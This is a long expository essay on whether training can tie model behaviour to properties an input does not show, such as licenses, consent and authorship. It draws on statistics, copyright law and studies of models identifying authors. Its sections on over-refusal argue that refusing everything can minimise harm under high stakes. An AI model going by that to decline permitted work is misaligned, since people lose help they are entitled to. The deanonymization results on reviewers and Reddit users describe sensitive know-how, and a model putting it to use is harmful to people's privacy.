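# Can training remove behaviors tied to properties that inputs do not show?

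## Categories defined by origin or permission rather than content

Developers train language models to refuse certain requests. Most refusal rules concern content, because some content, such as instructions for building a bomb, is dangerous whoever wrote it. Other rules depend on facts outside the content. A developer may want a model to decline to copy text that the owner has not licensed, or to grade an essay the same way whether a person or a machine wrote it. These rules raise a difficulty that content rules do not, because two identical files can belong to different categories.

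Suppose a programmer publishes the same twenty-line function, which converts dates from one format to another, in two software packages. One package carries the permissive MIT license, which lets anyone reuse the code, even in a commercial product, if they credit the author. The other carries the GNU General Public License (GPL), a copyleft license that requires anyone who distributes a work derived from the code to put that work under the GPL too. A company that sells closed-source software tells its coding model to reproduce existing functions only where the license allows. An employee pastes in the function and asks the model to build it into the product. The model should comply if the employee copied it from the MIT package, but decline, or at least send the employee to that package, if it came from the GPL one, even though the code is identical in both.

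Programmers do publish the same code under more than one license. A sample notice in Savannah's *Dual licensing*, a help page from a site that hosts free-software projects, offers one file under the GPL or, at the recipient's option, the Eclipse Public License. Copying also places identical files under different licenses, on a far larger scale. In *Cracks in The Stack*, Jahanshahi and Mockus (2025) examined the Stack v2, a collection of source code for training coding models. They matched files by hash, a short code that depends only on a file's content, and looked for each file across nearly all public software projects. Of 582.9 million unique files, 90.3 million appeared in more than one project. For 60.9 million of those, the project listed as the source in the dataset was not the first to publish the file, and in 22.5 million cases the two projects' licenses differed. In 1,024,095 cases,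 the dataset listed a permissive license but the earliest project had a restrictive one. The researchers assumed that a project's license covers every file in it, which is not always true, so the counts measure legal risk, not proven violations.

### Hidden properties

A hidden property is a fact about an input, such as its license, that nobody can determine from the input itself. The blog post *What Colour are your bits?* (2004), by mskala, gives an early and clear account of the idea. It borrows the color-coded security clearances of the game Paranoia, using "Colour" for facts such as who made a file and where it came from. In the post, mskala argues that Colour cannot be a mathematical function of the bits, because such a function would give identical bits the same Colour, while lawyers treat identical bits differently according to their history. In one example, a friend recorded John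 Cage's silent composition *4'33"* by running a software synthesizer with the volume at zero. The resulting file was identical to a compressed file of zeros that anyone could have made without performing anything.

The same post offers viruses as a contrast. Whether a file contains a virus may be very hard to work out, but it depends only on the bits, so identical files are either all infected or all clean. A better detector can therefore find a well-disguised virus, but no detector can determine the license from the twenty lines alone.

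### Origin and status

Many properties lie between those extremes, and they relate to the content in different ways. Origin, meaning who or what produced an input, shapes the content and so may leave traces in it. Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text*, gave models a single text and asked which AI system had written it. Claude Opus 5.5 named the right company for 98% of texts generated by Anthropic, OpenAI and Google models, but for at most 35% of texts from eight other laboratories. Models usually mistook the writing of Moonshot's Kimi K3 for Claude's. Origin can therefore leave strong traces, traces that point to the wrong source, or, as with the silent recording, no traces.

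Status is the permission attached to an input: its license, the consent of the people in it, whether someone obtained the copy lawfully. Status usually did not shape the content. As mskala notes, a photograph of two people having sex does not show whether they consented to the sex, let alone to the photograph. Status can also change while the content stays the same. Kandpal, Lester and colleagues (2025) gathered eight terabytes of openly licensed or public domain text for *The Common Pile v0.1*, and warn that owners may have changed their licenses since the team recorded them in late 2024. Copyright also expires, which makes a protected book free to copy overnight.

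Two people who hold the same file on the same day can have different permissions. The owners of the MySQL database have offered it to everyone under the GPL and to paying customers under a proprietary license. *Proprietary relicensing*, part of a handbook on running free-software projects, explains that the GPL's terms bind everyone except the owner. Whether code may go into a closed product therefore depends on the file, the person and the date.

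People often record the status beside the content, and a model can read a notice at the top of a file. But the notice can be missing or wrong. *Open Source, Hidden Costs* (2025), a review of research on license management, lists as an open problem that developers alter or drop license headers when they reuse code. Kandpal and colleagues describe "license laundering", in which someone other than the owner redistributes a work under a license the owner never granted. They also point out that the license on a large text collection may not extend to the documents inside it. Settling such cases requires provenance, the record of where an item came from, how someone obtained it and on what terms.

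Sometimes status depends on origin. *A Low Similarity Score Does Not Show Independence after Source-Conditioned Repository Rewriting* (2026) concerns programmers who have an AI agent rewrite copyleft code so that they can release it under a permissive license. This is commonly understood to require either the copyright holders' agreement or new code that does not derive from the old. The established way to produce such code is a clean room, in which one team writes a specification from the original and a second team, which never reads the original, programs from the specification. An agent that can read the original while it writes removes that separation. Its output may share few lines with the old program and still derive from it. This is the reverse of the problem with the two packages, because here files that look different can have the same status.

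### Labels in training and labels in use

Developers change a model's behavior by training it on example inputs, each labeled with the response they want, such as "reproduce" or "decline". The model produces a response to each input, and a formula called the loss measures how far that response is from the label. An algorithm then adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, to lower the loss, and repeats this over many examples. Once the model is in use, its only input is the user's message and any text the developer's software adds to it.

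While preparing the training examples, the company can label each function correctly by checking its license records. But the employee's twenty lines come with no license record unless someone attaches one.

Machine-learning researchers study this gap under the name "learning using privileged information". *Toward Privileged Foundation Models* (2026) describes a set-up in which a teacher gives the learner triplets (x, x\*, y), where x is the ordinary input, x\* is extra information that will be missing later, and y is the correct answer. In *Quantifying the Value of Privileged Information Using a PAC-Bayesian Approach*, Bokov, Schmitt and colleagues (2026) give a medical example in which biopsy results help train an image classifier that will later receive only the image. They note that the final predictor must be a function of x alone, however good the extra information is. Privileged information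 can therefore change only which function of x the learner ends up with.

Information available only during training can still help a great deal. Supplying three-dimensional molecular coordinates during training improved models that predict what a protein does from its amino acid sequence alone. A protein's shape depends largely on its sequence, so the coordinates help the model find patterns that the sequence already contains. A license does not depend on the code in this way. Bokov and colleagues describe one method that takes a predictor trained with the extra information, x\*, and averages its output over the values x\* could have, given the input x. For the date function, x\* is the license, and the average is the same for both copies, which is the source of the formal limit on selective behavior.

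### Telling cases apart and treating them alike

Developers who worry about hidden properties want either selective removal or insensitivity. Selective removal means stopping a behavior on inputs that have the property while keeping it on inputs that do not. The software company wants this, which requires its model to tell the two packages apart. Unlearning, which changes a trained model so that it behaves as if it had not learned certain data, often has the same aim. Insensitivity means behaving the same whether or not an input has the property. A university that grades essays with a language model wants insensitivity to authorship, since a model may rate its own output above equally good work by others, a tendency called self-preference.

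Strong traces of origin in the inputs let a model select by origin, but the same traces can bias it. If two inputs are identical, a model treats them alike without any training, apart from random variation between runs, but it cannot select between them. Insensitivity to origin is also easy to achieve in ways nobody wants, for example with a coding model that refuses to reproduce any function, whatever its license.

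Researchers have a direct method for training insensitivity. *Position* (2026) defines invariances as changes to the input that should not change the output. In *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025) train for them by adding an irrelevant cue, such as the user's own opinion, to a question and teaching the model to respond as it did without the cue. They can build these pairs of prompts, with and without the cue, because the cue is text. Nobody can build such a pair for a bare license, because changing the license does not change the twenty lines.

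Consistency training does not teach models to follow only the correct hints. A selective fix would leave a model following hints that name the correct answer while resisting hints that name a wrong one. In *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity*, Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026) applied four versions of this training to two small open models, Gemma-2-2B-it and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. On questions that the models answered wrongly without a hint, both kinds of hint lost about the same influence. The drop for correct hints minus the drop for wrong ones ranged from −0.02 to +0.07, as a share of questions. The training objectives explain part of this, since a model can satisfy all of them by ignoring the hint. But rewriting one method's targets to account for whether the hint was right mostly produced a weaker fix, not a selective one. This test is close to the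 license case because the models did not know the answers to those questions, and so probably lacked the fact that separates a good hint from a bad one.

### Proxies, over-refusal and probes

When an input does not show a property, training may tie the behavior to a proxy, a visible cue that the model uses in place of the property the developer intended. For example, a model that has learned to decline code with a GPL notice at the top will comply once someone deletes the notice.

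It is not always easy to tell from a model's own explanations which proxies it uses. In the study by Desai and colleagues, Claude Opus 5.5 sometimes argued that a person must have written a text because a date in it came before the era of language models. When it argued this way about texts in which an AI had put human ideas into words, its accuracy on who wrote the prose fell from 80.3% to 35.4%. However, when the researchers changed every year to 2026 in 190 dated documents, Opus 5.5 and two other leading models changed at most four verdicts on either question (who wrote the prose or who had the ideas), no more than on a rerun. The weaker DeepSeek V4.1 Flash changed thirty of its verdicts on the ideas, so it was using the date as a proxy, while the stronger models mostly just cited it as a reason.

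Over-refusal means declining requests that the rules allow, and a common cause is reliance on proxies for harm. *Which Words a Model Fears* (2026) cites several benchmarks on which models refuse safe requests that contain unsafe-looking words. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) traces the problem to harmless wording in harmful training examples, which the model learns to refuse along with the harmful content. Properties that the input does not show can also lead to over-refusal. In *Bridging the Copyright Gap*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) report that models fine-tuned for copyright awareness still could not judge a work's current copyright status and often rejected material indiscriminately.

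A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train on a model's activations, the intermediate numbers the model computes while processing an input, to test whether they carry certain information. A successful probe shows that the information is present, but *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) cautions that this does not establish that the model uses it.

### Three views

One view is that training cannot make a model respond to hidden properties, because its response depends on its input, which does not include the training labels. Another is that models can infer a hidden property, because real inputs that differ in it are rarely identical otherwise and usually contain clues in their style or context, or resemble something in the training data. A third is that someone must look up the property and either add it to the input or act on it before the model responds.

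These views differ on how many real cases resemble the two packages, where the content does not determine the category, and how many resemble an essay by a well-known model, where it nearly does. They also differ on whether a good guess is enough. A grader's suspicion that a machine wrote an essay may justify a second look, but a company that ships GPL code in a closed product is in breach however reasonable its model's guess was. Finally, they differ on how far anyone can rely on records. Tags are only more bits, as mskala observes, and anyone along the way can remove them. In many cases no record exists. *Ensuring Open Source Integrity* (Jahanshahi, Vasilescu and Mockus, 2026) traced copied code across public software projects and found a potential license problem in 39.4% of the pairs of projects that shared it. In a sample of high-risk pairs, the projects' declared dependencies, which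 is where compliance tools usually look, revealed only 2.43% of the copying.

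## The view that training cannot reach such categories

This view starts from the fact that a trained model responds only to its input. The input, x, includes any earlier conversation and attached files, and z is the hidden property. The model refuses x with probability r(x), so it is equally likely to refuse two requests with the same x, whatever their z.

Random variation between runs does not weaken the argument. Suppose a model declines the date-conversion function in three runs out of ten. That rate is the same for the employee who copied the function from the MIT package and the one who copied it from the GPL package. Further training can change the rate to anything from zero to ten out of ten, but it changes equally for both employees.

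A developer might accept this and hope for a good approximation. In the 2004 post on Colour, mskala describes programmers who know that Colour is not a function of the bits but hope to find a function that imitates it closely enough.

Sometimes the content contains no trace of the status, which leaves nothing to base an approximation on. The same post discusses Monolith, a program that mixes a copyrighted file with a public one to produce what looks like random noise, supposedly free of copyright. mskala explains that a lawyer would treat the noise as copyrighted because it came from a copyrighted file, even if a random number generator could have produced the same bits.

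### Inputs that overlap

Most requests are not exact copies of one another, so the view also needs a version for inputs that are merely similar. Let P(x) be the probability that a request from the restricted category has the content x, and let Q(x) be the same probability for the permitted category. The total variation distance between P and Q is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any one set of inputs. It is 0 if the two distributions are the same and 1 if no input can occur in both. An equivalent formula, in which Σ adds over all possible inputs, is:

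TV(P, Q) = ½ Σ |P(x) − Q(x)|

The model's refusal rate inside the restricted category, minus its refusal rate outside, cannot exceed this distance. The proof starts by writing out the difference:

inside rate − outside rate = Σ r(x) [P(x) − Q(x)]

Let A be the set of inputs that are more likely under P than under Q. Inputs outside A add zero or a negative amount, so dropping them cannot lower the total. For inputs in A, r(x) is at most 1, so replacing it with 1 cannot lower the total either. The difference is therefore at most P(A) − Q(A), which by definition is no more than the total variation distance. A model that refuses everything in A and nothing else reaches the bound.

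The result is standard in statistics, and researchers have mostly applied it to detecting AI-written text. Garland (2026), in *AI Detectors Fail Diverse Student Populations*, uses it to show that no detector's hit rate can exceed its false-alarm rate by more than the total variation (TV) distance between human and machine writing. Schnell (2026), in *Who Wrote This?*, shows that when both sources are equally common, the lowest possible error rate for any algorithm is ½(1 − TV).

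Suppose a model receives requests to reproduce text, some restricted and some permitted. A visible cue, such as a copyright notice, appears in 80% of the restricted requests and 20% of the permitted ones, and nothing else in the requests helps to separate the two categories. The total variation distance between the categories is then 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6, so the model's refusal rates for them can differ by at most 60 percentage points.

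| What the model refuses | Restricted requests stopped (of 200) | Permitted requests refused (of 800) | Difference in refusal rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 points |
| Requests with the cue | 160 | 160 | 60 points |
| Requests with the cue and half of the rest | 180 | 480 | 30 points |
| Everything | 200 | 800 | 0 points |

A model that refuses every request with the cue reaches the bound, but half of its refusals are still mistakes. The remaining 40 restricted requests lack the cue, as do 640 permitted ones, so the model wrongly refuses 16 permitted requests, on average, for each additional restricted request it stops. To stop all 40, it must refuse every request.

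Some common measures, such as AUROC, make such a detector look better than it is. AUROC is the chance that a detector scores a random item from the target category higher than a random item from outside it. *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?* (2023) shows that, at a given total variation distance (TV), AUROC is at most ½ + TV − TV²/2. At a distance of 0.6, that limit is 0.92, which looks close to perfect, but the refusal rates cannot differ by more than 60 percentage points.

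### Perfect labels

The bound holds even if every label is correct. Suppose the developer checks every license and labels all 1,000 requests correctly. Of the 320 requests with the cue, 160 are labeled "decline" and 160 are labeled "reproduce". The usual loss for a yes-or-no prediction is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives to the correct label. If the model gives "decline" the probability q, the total loss on these requests is −160 log q − 160 log(1 − q), which is smallest at q = ½. For the 680 requests without the cue, the same calculation gives q = 40/680, or about 6%. These are the probabilities of z given x. A hundred times as much data in the same proportions would give the same two numbers. A large model could lower its training loss further by memorizing individual requests, but that would not help with new ones.

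The developer must then decide how the model should respond at 50% and at 6%. Refusing on the cue makes 200 mistakes (160 wrong refusals and 40 misses), and never refusing also makes 200, so the choice depends on how much worse one kind of mistake is than the other. If a missed restricted request is more than 16 times as bad as a wrong refusal, the developer minimizes harm by having the model refuse everything. Over-refusal can therefore be the correct response to high stakes and a weak cue, rather than a fault in training.

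The probabilities also depend on how common each category is. A developer who trains on equal numbers of restricted and permitted requests will get a model that assigns an 80% probability of restriction when the cue is present, although the true figure in use is 50%. Schnell gives the starker example of a detector that flags 95% of AI-written essays and wrongly flags 5% of human ones. Its flags are correct 95% of the time if half of all essays come from AI, but only about 16% of the time if 1% do. Schnell also points out that an essay is certain to be machine-written only if no human could have written it. Similarly, content is certain to be under a restrictive license only if nobody could ever have published it on permissive terms.

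The bound applies to averages, and the mistakes can fall heavily on one group. Garland proves that the false-alarm rate for any group of students is at least the detector's hit rate minus the distance between that group's writing and AI output. The same inequality applies to permissions. Novelists who ask a model to reformat chapters of their own books send requests that look almost exactly like those of people copying someone else's novel. If the distance between the two groups' requests is 0.1, a model that stops 80% of the copiers must refuse at least 70% of the novelists, even if it rarely refuses other permitted requests. Protecting every group can also sharply reduce the hit rate. In one of Garland's examples, a university wants no honest student to face more than a 1% risk of a false accusation, but one student's writing is within 0.05 of the machine's. Its detector can catch at most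 6% of AI-written work. Garland chose these figures for illustration, and nobody has measured the actual distances.

### When permission changes

The argument from change is that the correct response to a single input can change after training. Suppose a model finishes training in June and a novel's copyright expires at the end of December. The model should refuse to reproduce a chapter on December 31 and comply on January 1. If the request and the weights are the same on both days, the probability of refusal is also the same. Retraining in January fixes this case, but the new model is right only until the next change.

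Expiry is the easier case because it follows a rule. If the developer's software adds the date to every request, the two requests are no longer identical, and a model that has the relevant dates and the length of the copyright term can work out whether the copyright has expired. Consent, however, can be withdrawn at any time. A woman who agreed in March that an app could edit her photograph may change her mind in May, and the model cannot infer this from the photograph or the date.

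Permission to use text for training can change in this way too. Scharrenberg and Sun (2025), in *Copyright Infringement by Large Language Models in the EU*, explain that European law lets developers mine works they can lawfully access unless the owner has reserved the right. Owners do this in several places, including a site's terms of service and robots.txt, a file of instructions for automated visitors. A newspaper can therefore edit robots.txt to change what a developer may collect from then on, without changing any of its articles.

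Scharrenberg and Sun also describe cases where a complete record of how a company obtained an article would not settle its legal status. The law does not define "lawful access", so until a court rules, it is unclear whether a developer who breaks a website's terms of service still has it.

### Bought and pirated copies of the same books

In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, three authors sued Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. The case depended on differences in how the company had obtained copies of the same books. Anthropic downloaded over seven million pirated copies of books in 2021 and 2022. In 2024 it began buying millions of print books, which contractors cut up and scanned. Six of the authors' titles, including Andrea Bartz's *The Herd* and Kirk Wallace Johnson's *The Feather Thief*, were in both collections.

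In the *Order on Fair Use* (2025), Judge William Alsup of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled that fair use, which permits some copying without the owner's consent, covered Anthropic's scanning of books it had bought, because each digital copy merely replaced a paper one. He ruled that fair use did not cover keeping pirated copies in a permanent library. He added that buying a book later would not absolve Anthropic of liability for having pirated it, though it might affect the damages.

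American courts weigh four factors in deciding fair use, and one of them, the nature of the copyrighted work, concerns the book's content. *Bartz v. Anthropic PBC*, the U.S. Copyright Office's summary of the ruling, records that this factor weighed against Anthropic for every copy, bought or pirated. The differences came from the other three factors, which concern the purpose of the copying, the amount copied and the effect on the market. The judge could therefore distinguish two copies of *The Herd* only by what Anthropic had done with them and how it had got them.

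The bought and pirated files differed somewhat, since the bought books were scanned into PDF files, while the pirate libraries held e-books as well as scans. A classifier might use the format as a proxy for piracy, but it would fail on a pirated scan, and the ruling did not make piracy depend on the format. Before training, Anthropic also removed some of the remaining differences by stripping out material such as headers and page numbers and converting the text into numbers.

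The ruling gives less support to the broader claim that unauthorized training taints the resulting model. Alsup held that training on the books was fair use and called it "exceedingly transformative". The plaintiffs had not alleged that Claude gave users infringing text, and he wrote that such outputs would have made it a different case. He doubted that anyone could justify downloading a pirated copy of a book that was for sale, even for a later fair use, but did not decide the case on that ground.

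The parties settled before the planned trial over the pirated library, so no appeals court reviewed these rulings. According to ABC News' *Judge approves a $1.5B Anthropic settlement over pirated books* (2026), the company will pay about $3,000 per book for more than 482,000 books, and authors or publishers have claimed about 91% of them. Judge Araceli Martínez-Olguín gave final approval on July 20, 2026. According to the official website, Anthropic Copyright Settlement, the first payments, about 70% of each award, are expected the week of November 23.

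### Data lineage instead of outputs

*Position: No Retroactive Cure for Infringement during Training*, a paper in the 2026 program of the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), applies similar reasoning to whole models. Utsunomiya, Isonuma and colleagues criticize an assumption they call output equivalence, which holds that if a developer alters a model to behave like one that never learned from certain data, the law should treat it as if it had never done so. For the sake of argument, they grant that the alteration works perfectly, so that for every input the altered model gives each output with the same probability as a model retrained without the data.

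They argue that the developer would still be liable, because compliance "hinges on data lineage, not the outputs". Unauthorized copying is complete as soon as it happens. Deleting the copy later may reduce the damages but cannot undo the copying, just as a thief who returns stolen goods has still stolen them. On this argument, two models with identical behavior can differ in legal status, as two identical files can, and testing their outputs could never show which model had the lawful history.

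Contracts are another example. In *ProCD v. Zeidenberg* (1996), which the paper cites, an American appeals court enforced a consumer-only license against a man who used a company's telephone listings commercially, even though copyright did not protect the listings. Anyone not bound by such a license could have used the same names and numbers freely.

Utsunomiya and colleagues' argument is weaker where they assume that unauthorized training itself infringes copyright, since Alsup held the opposite on the facts in *Bartz*. They cite that ruling as a sign that a developer's lack of "clean hands" weighs against fair use, but Alsup wrote that he did not base the decision on Anthropic's bad faith. They also argue that a model's weights remain an infringing copy because someone could still extract the protected text from them. That is plausible if the developer has only added an output filter, but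 harder to defend for the perfectly altered model they assume elsewhere, which may no longer contain recoverable text. These objections don't affect their argument about acquisition, which requires only an unlawful copy at the start.

### How far context and knowledge help

The best objection to this view is that it proves little about ordinary use, where exact duplicates may be rare and requests come with context that a model can combine with its knowledge of the world.

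The mathematics supports part of this reply. The bound applies to whatever input the model receives, so it must be recalculated when information is added. As Schnell notes, extra text can never make the best possible classifier worse, though it may not make it better. Suppose the 1,000 requests contain a second cue with the same frequencies, and that the two cues occur independently within each category. The largest possible difference in refusal rates is still 60 points, but a model that refuses only requests with both cues now stops 128 restricted requests and wrongly refuses 32 permitted ones. With three such cues the largest difference rises to 79 points, and with nine to 96. *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* (2023) proves more generally that if two distributions differ at all, the distance between them approaches 1 as the number of independent samples grows.

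The condition that the distributions differ matters most for status. A longer essay can make its author easier to identify because each new paragraph may contain fresh traces of the author, but a longer excerpt from a program need not provide more evidence of its license. If neither the license nor the code influenced the other, the distance between the distributions is 0 regardless of the excerpt's length.

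The rarity of exact duplicates does not help much either. Jahanshahi and Mockus found conflicting licenses for only about 4% of the unique files in the Stack v2. If that overlap were the only obstacle, a model could get nearly every case right. But if every programmer wrote a unique file and chose its license by tossing a coin, a model could memorize the licenses in its training data and would still have to guess for every other file, because nothing in a new file would help to predict its license.

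Because real licenses are not assigned at random, an input may contain clues to its license. A file's path, imports and project may all be informative, and a model may recognize a famous novel and know that it is in copyright. How much these clues reveal has to be measured, since it cannot be worked out from the bound alone. If a classifier has accuracy a on equal numbers of both categories, the distance is at least 2a − 1, so 80% accuracy would establish a distance of at least 0.6. But Garland warns that a classifier's failure does not show that the distance is small, because a better classifier might succeed. Failed attempts to train a selective model therefore cannot prove this view, though a successful attempt can refute it for a particular kind of input.

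A model in conversation can also ask for missing information. Schnell contrasts the detector, which has only a finished essay, with the interrogator in Alan Turing's imitation game, who can ask more questions. A coding model can ask the employee which package the function came from, and the answer becomes part of x. This works as long as the employee knows the answer and gives it honestly. If people learn that a model will grant a request when they say "I wrote this", those who did not write the text have a reason to say it too, and the claim becomes less useful for telling the two categories apart.

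## The view that models can infer the property

A model's response can depend only on its input, but an input may reveal far more than its writer intended. On this view, ordinary training already gives a language model much of the ability to infer hidden properties, because inferring who wrote a passage helps it predict the rest. A developer who wants the model to treat some authors differently then only has to train it to link a behavior to a property it already infers.

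### Why prediction rewards identifying the author

Developers first train a language model on a huge collection of documents to predict each word from the words before it. *Language Models as Agent Models* (Andreas, 2022) argues that a model trained this way can infer properties of a passage's likely writer, such as their beliefs and goals, and that these inferences influence the text it generates.

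Andreas demonstrates the idea with an imaginary encyclopedia. A third of its authors believe one set of statements (A), a third believe a different set (B), and a third believe everything in both, even where the sets contradict. Each article is a list of ten statements that its author believes. Andreas trained a small neural network on 10,000 of these articles without any record of who wrote which. A probe that read the network's internal state partway through a new article identified the type of author 98% of the time.

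The network learned this because tracking the author improves its predictions. Suppose the two sets are equally large and share no statements, and the probe reads the network after five statements. An author who believes only A always starts with five A statements, but an author who believes everything does so in only one of 32 articles. After five A statements, the odds are therefore 32 to 1 that the author believes only A. A network that tracks the author can assign a 98.5% probability to the next statement also coming from A, while one that ignores the author can assign only 50%. Better predictions lower the loss, so training favors networks that track the author, even though nobody set this as a goal.

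The same arithmetic shows that inference can take a model only as far as overlapping inputs allow. One in 16 articles by authors who believe everything begins with five statements from a single set, so up to that point it looks exactly like the work of a one-sided author. Such articles make up about 2% of the encyclopedia, so no method could be more than about 98% accurate after five statements, and the probe reached that accuracy.

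The network's record of the author also affected its output. When Andreas set its starting state to the average for A-only articles, it generated A-type text 89% of the time. Andreas describes a similar result with real text. In a 2017 experiment, Radford and colleagues trained a network on 82 million Amazon product reviews without the star ratings, and found a single unit that predicted with 92% accuracy whether a review was favorable. Fixing that unit at a high or low value made the network write favorable or unfavorable reviews.

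These experiments make it plausible that a developer could train a model to decline one writer's work without first teaching it to recognize the writer. Neither experiment tested this, because neither trained a network to refuse or comply depending on the author. Andreas also notes that real models infer authors less cleanly than the toy network did.

*Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) argues that capable models must represent much more than the author, since what people write depends on their surroundings. It adds that each further detail about the world improves predictions less than the last. A publisher's habits and a software project's choice of license are part of those surroundings, so in principle a model might learn them.

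But training a model to predict text rewards it for inferring a property only if the property helps with the prediction. An author's identity helps because it changes which words are likely to come next. A license may help to predict the notice at the top of a file, but whether the date-conversion function came from the MIT package or the GPL package does not help to predict its twenty lines. The argument is therefore much stronger for origin than for status.

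### Telling human writing from AI writing

The strongest evidence that models can infer a text's origin comes from tests that Desai and colleagues published in December 2026. They asked general-purpose models whether a person or an AI wrote a text, which company's AI wrote it, or which person did. Each time, the model received one text and a prompt, with no tools, web access, list of candidates or samples of anyone's writing, so it could use only the text and what it had learned in training.

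The researchers asked ten models whether a person or an AI had written each of 36,427 documents from 24 public datasets, which included peer reviews, student essays, news and fiction. They compared the models with Pangram 4.1, a commercial detector built for the task. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and Pangram each caught 97% of the texts written entirely by AI. Of 9,687 English documents written by people, Carbon wrongly flagged one and Pangram flagged none.

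A general-purpose model can therefore respond very differently to human and AI writing, even though the text isn't labeled. Under the formal limit, a gap of about 97 percentage points between the hit rate and the false-alarm rate means that the total variation distance between the two kinds of writing in these datasets is at least about 0.97. Garland's warning about individual groups still applies, because an average over 24 datasets can hide errors on students whose prose resembles a machine's.

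Accuracy was lower on text in which a person supplied the ideas and an AI wrote, rewrote or polished the prose. Carbon, Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol correctly labeled the prose as AI-written in 81% to 83% of these documents. The definition of the category explains some of the errors. The benchmarks count any human text that has passed through a model as AI prose, and the lightest edits in one dataset changed a median of 2% of the words. Pangram calls a text AI-assisted only above a certain amount of editing, so the researchers did not score Pangram on these documents. Even with a complete record of the edits, someone would still have to decide how much editing makes a text "AI-written".

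The wording of the prompt also mattered. In a separate comparison on about 5,500 documents, Desai and colleagues asked GPT-6.1 Sol who had come up with a text's ideas. With a bare question, it wrongly credited an AI in 22.9% of the cases where a person had supplied them. With a prompt that defined the terms and asked the model to weigh the evidence before answering, the figure fell to 2.2% on the same texts. A model fixing code or summarizing an essay gets no such prompt, so its ability to identify an author when asked does not show that it will consider the author during other tasks.

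Models have improved quickly at this task. The researchers tested 72 models on a sample of 860 documents, measuring how often each correctly identified the source of both the prose and the ideas. OpenAI's GPT-4o (August 2024) did so 27% of the time, compared with 59% for GPT-5.2 (December 2025) and 91% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 (November 2026). Accuracy correlated strongly with a general index of model capability (0.94). An older model's failure is therefore weak evidence that a property cannot be inferred.

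### Memorized texts and telltale dates

Because the benchmarks are public, a model might have seen the documents, and even their labels, during training. To check for this, Desai and colleagues tested Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol on 200 stories that appeared after both models' training data ended. Accuracy was at most 3.4 percentage points lower than on the fiction in the main collection.

They also collected 1,000 American news articles and opinion pieces from November 10 and 11, 2026, after every model in the comparison had been released. The leading models agreed with Pangram on 93% to 98% of them. Agreement was high partly because Pangram labeled 812 of the articles human, so a model that called every article human would have agreed on 81%. Of the 188 articles that Pangram labeled AI, Fable 5.2 flagged 95%, but Carbon flagged only 78% and Opus 5.5 only 77%. Nobody knows for certain whether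 a person or an AI wrote each article, so some of the disagreements may be Pangram's mistakes.

A date could also reveal the answer, but the stronger models' verdicts barely changed when the researchers set every year to 2026. The models may still have relied on a text's age, which they could guess from the people, products and events it mentions.

### Naming the company or the person

To test whether the company whose AI wrote a text could be identified, the researchers had 34 models from 11 companies write 2,542 stories, news articles and opinion pieces from shared prompts. Their largest test of identifying human authors used 15,136 peer reviews that 3,342 people wrote for the 2020 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML). The table shows these results alongside those for distinguishing human from AI prose in the 860-document sample.

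| Model | Human or AI prose | Company: Anthropic, OpenAI or Google | Company: eight others | ICML reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 94% | 99.8% | 35% | 55% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 93% | 98% | 20% | 49% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 93% | 98% | 12% | 38% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 93% | 59% | 0.2% | 22% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 71% | 29% | 0.1% | 5% |

A model that does well on one question about a text's origin won't necessarily do well on another. GPT-6.1 Sol detects AI prose about as well as the models ranked above it, but it is far worse at naming the company whose model wrote the text, because it answers "OpenAI" or "Anthropic" nearly every time.

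The near-perfect scores in the third column measure how often a model recognizes text from the three largest companies, not how often it is right when it names one of them. Fable 5.2 was right only 51% of the time when it named Anthropic and 39% when it named OpenAI, because it also attributed many texts from smaller companies to them. These percentages depend on the share of text from smaller companies, which supplied 21 of the 34 models. Fable 5.2's answers would be right more often where most AI text comes from the three largest.

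Some of the errors follow from how companies train their models. Fable 5.2 correctly named Moonshot for 93% of texts by its model Kimi K2.5 and 77% of texts by Kimi K2.6, but for none by their successor, Kimi K3. It attributed nearly all of the K3 texts to Claude. Desai and colleagues cite an advisory in which US government agencies reported that Moonshot had trained K3 on Claude's output. A separate comparison of word frequencies and punctuation also found K3's writing closest to that of a Claude model. The resemblance is therefore real, but it comes from K3's training and doesn't identify the company whose model wrote the text. A model trained to decline Claude's writing based on its style would probably decline K3's too.

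The ICML result is more surprising, since the model had to name one person out of everyone it had read about. Neither the reviews nor the record of who wrote them had been public, so the model could not have memorized the answers. Hal Daumé III, one of the paper's authors, had been a program chair of the conference and ran the tests alone, without showing the reviews to his coauthors. When Daumé gave Fable 5.2 the conference's public list of 3,672 reviewers and a sample of 2,000 reviews, its accuracy rose from 55% to 76%. Its accuracy could not have exceeded 84%, because some reviewers had kept their names off the list.

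A model might name an author just by knowing who works on a subject. The researchers tested this on 34 recent papers about language processing. Opus 5.5 named one of a paper's authors 12% of the time when given five keywords, 53% when given the title and abstract, and 76% when given the full text. Style clearly matters too. When the researchers had another model disguise the style of 398 private reviews that colleagues had contributed, Opus 5.5's accuracy fell from 41% to about 16%.

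Fable 5.2's confidence ratings also helped indicate which of its answers were right. On texts from public sources, it rated its confidence at 25% or more for a quarter of its answers, and 87% of those were right. Only 0.3% of all its answers named the wrong person with a confidence of 80% or more. A developer could therefore have such a model act on an author's identity only above some confidence threshold, though it would then miss many cases. This method would fail with DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, whose confidence averaged 43% when only 5% of its answers were right.

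### Authors the models do not know

Accuracy depends heavily on how much of a person's writing a model has seen. Desai and colleagues gave each model only a name or username and had it rate its familiarity with that person from 0 to 3. Opus 5.5 named the writer of 92% of stories by authors it rated as very familiar. It identified the writer of none of 91 stories by unknown authors, and of under 2% of all texts by people it rated 0. Fable 5.2 named the reviewer for 76% of ICML reviews by people it rated 3, and for none by people it rated 0.

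The 55% figure for ICML therefore describes people who publish research in the field that model developers read most. The rate can be much lower for other people. On Reddit, Fable 5.2 named the account behind 69% of comments by users with more than 500 posts and comments in the same forum over the past year, but only 2% of comments by users with none.

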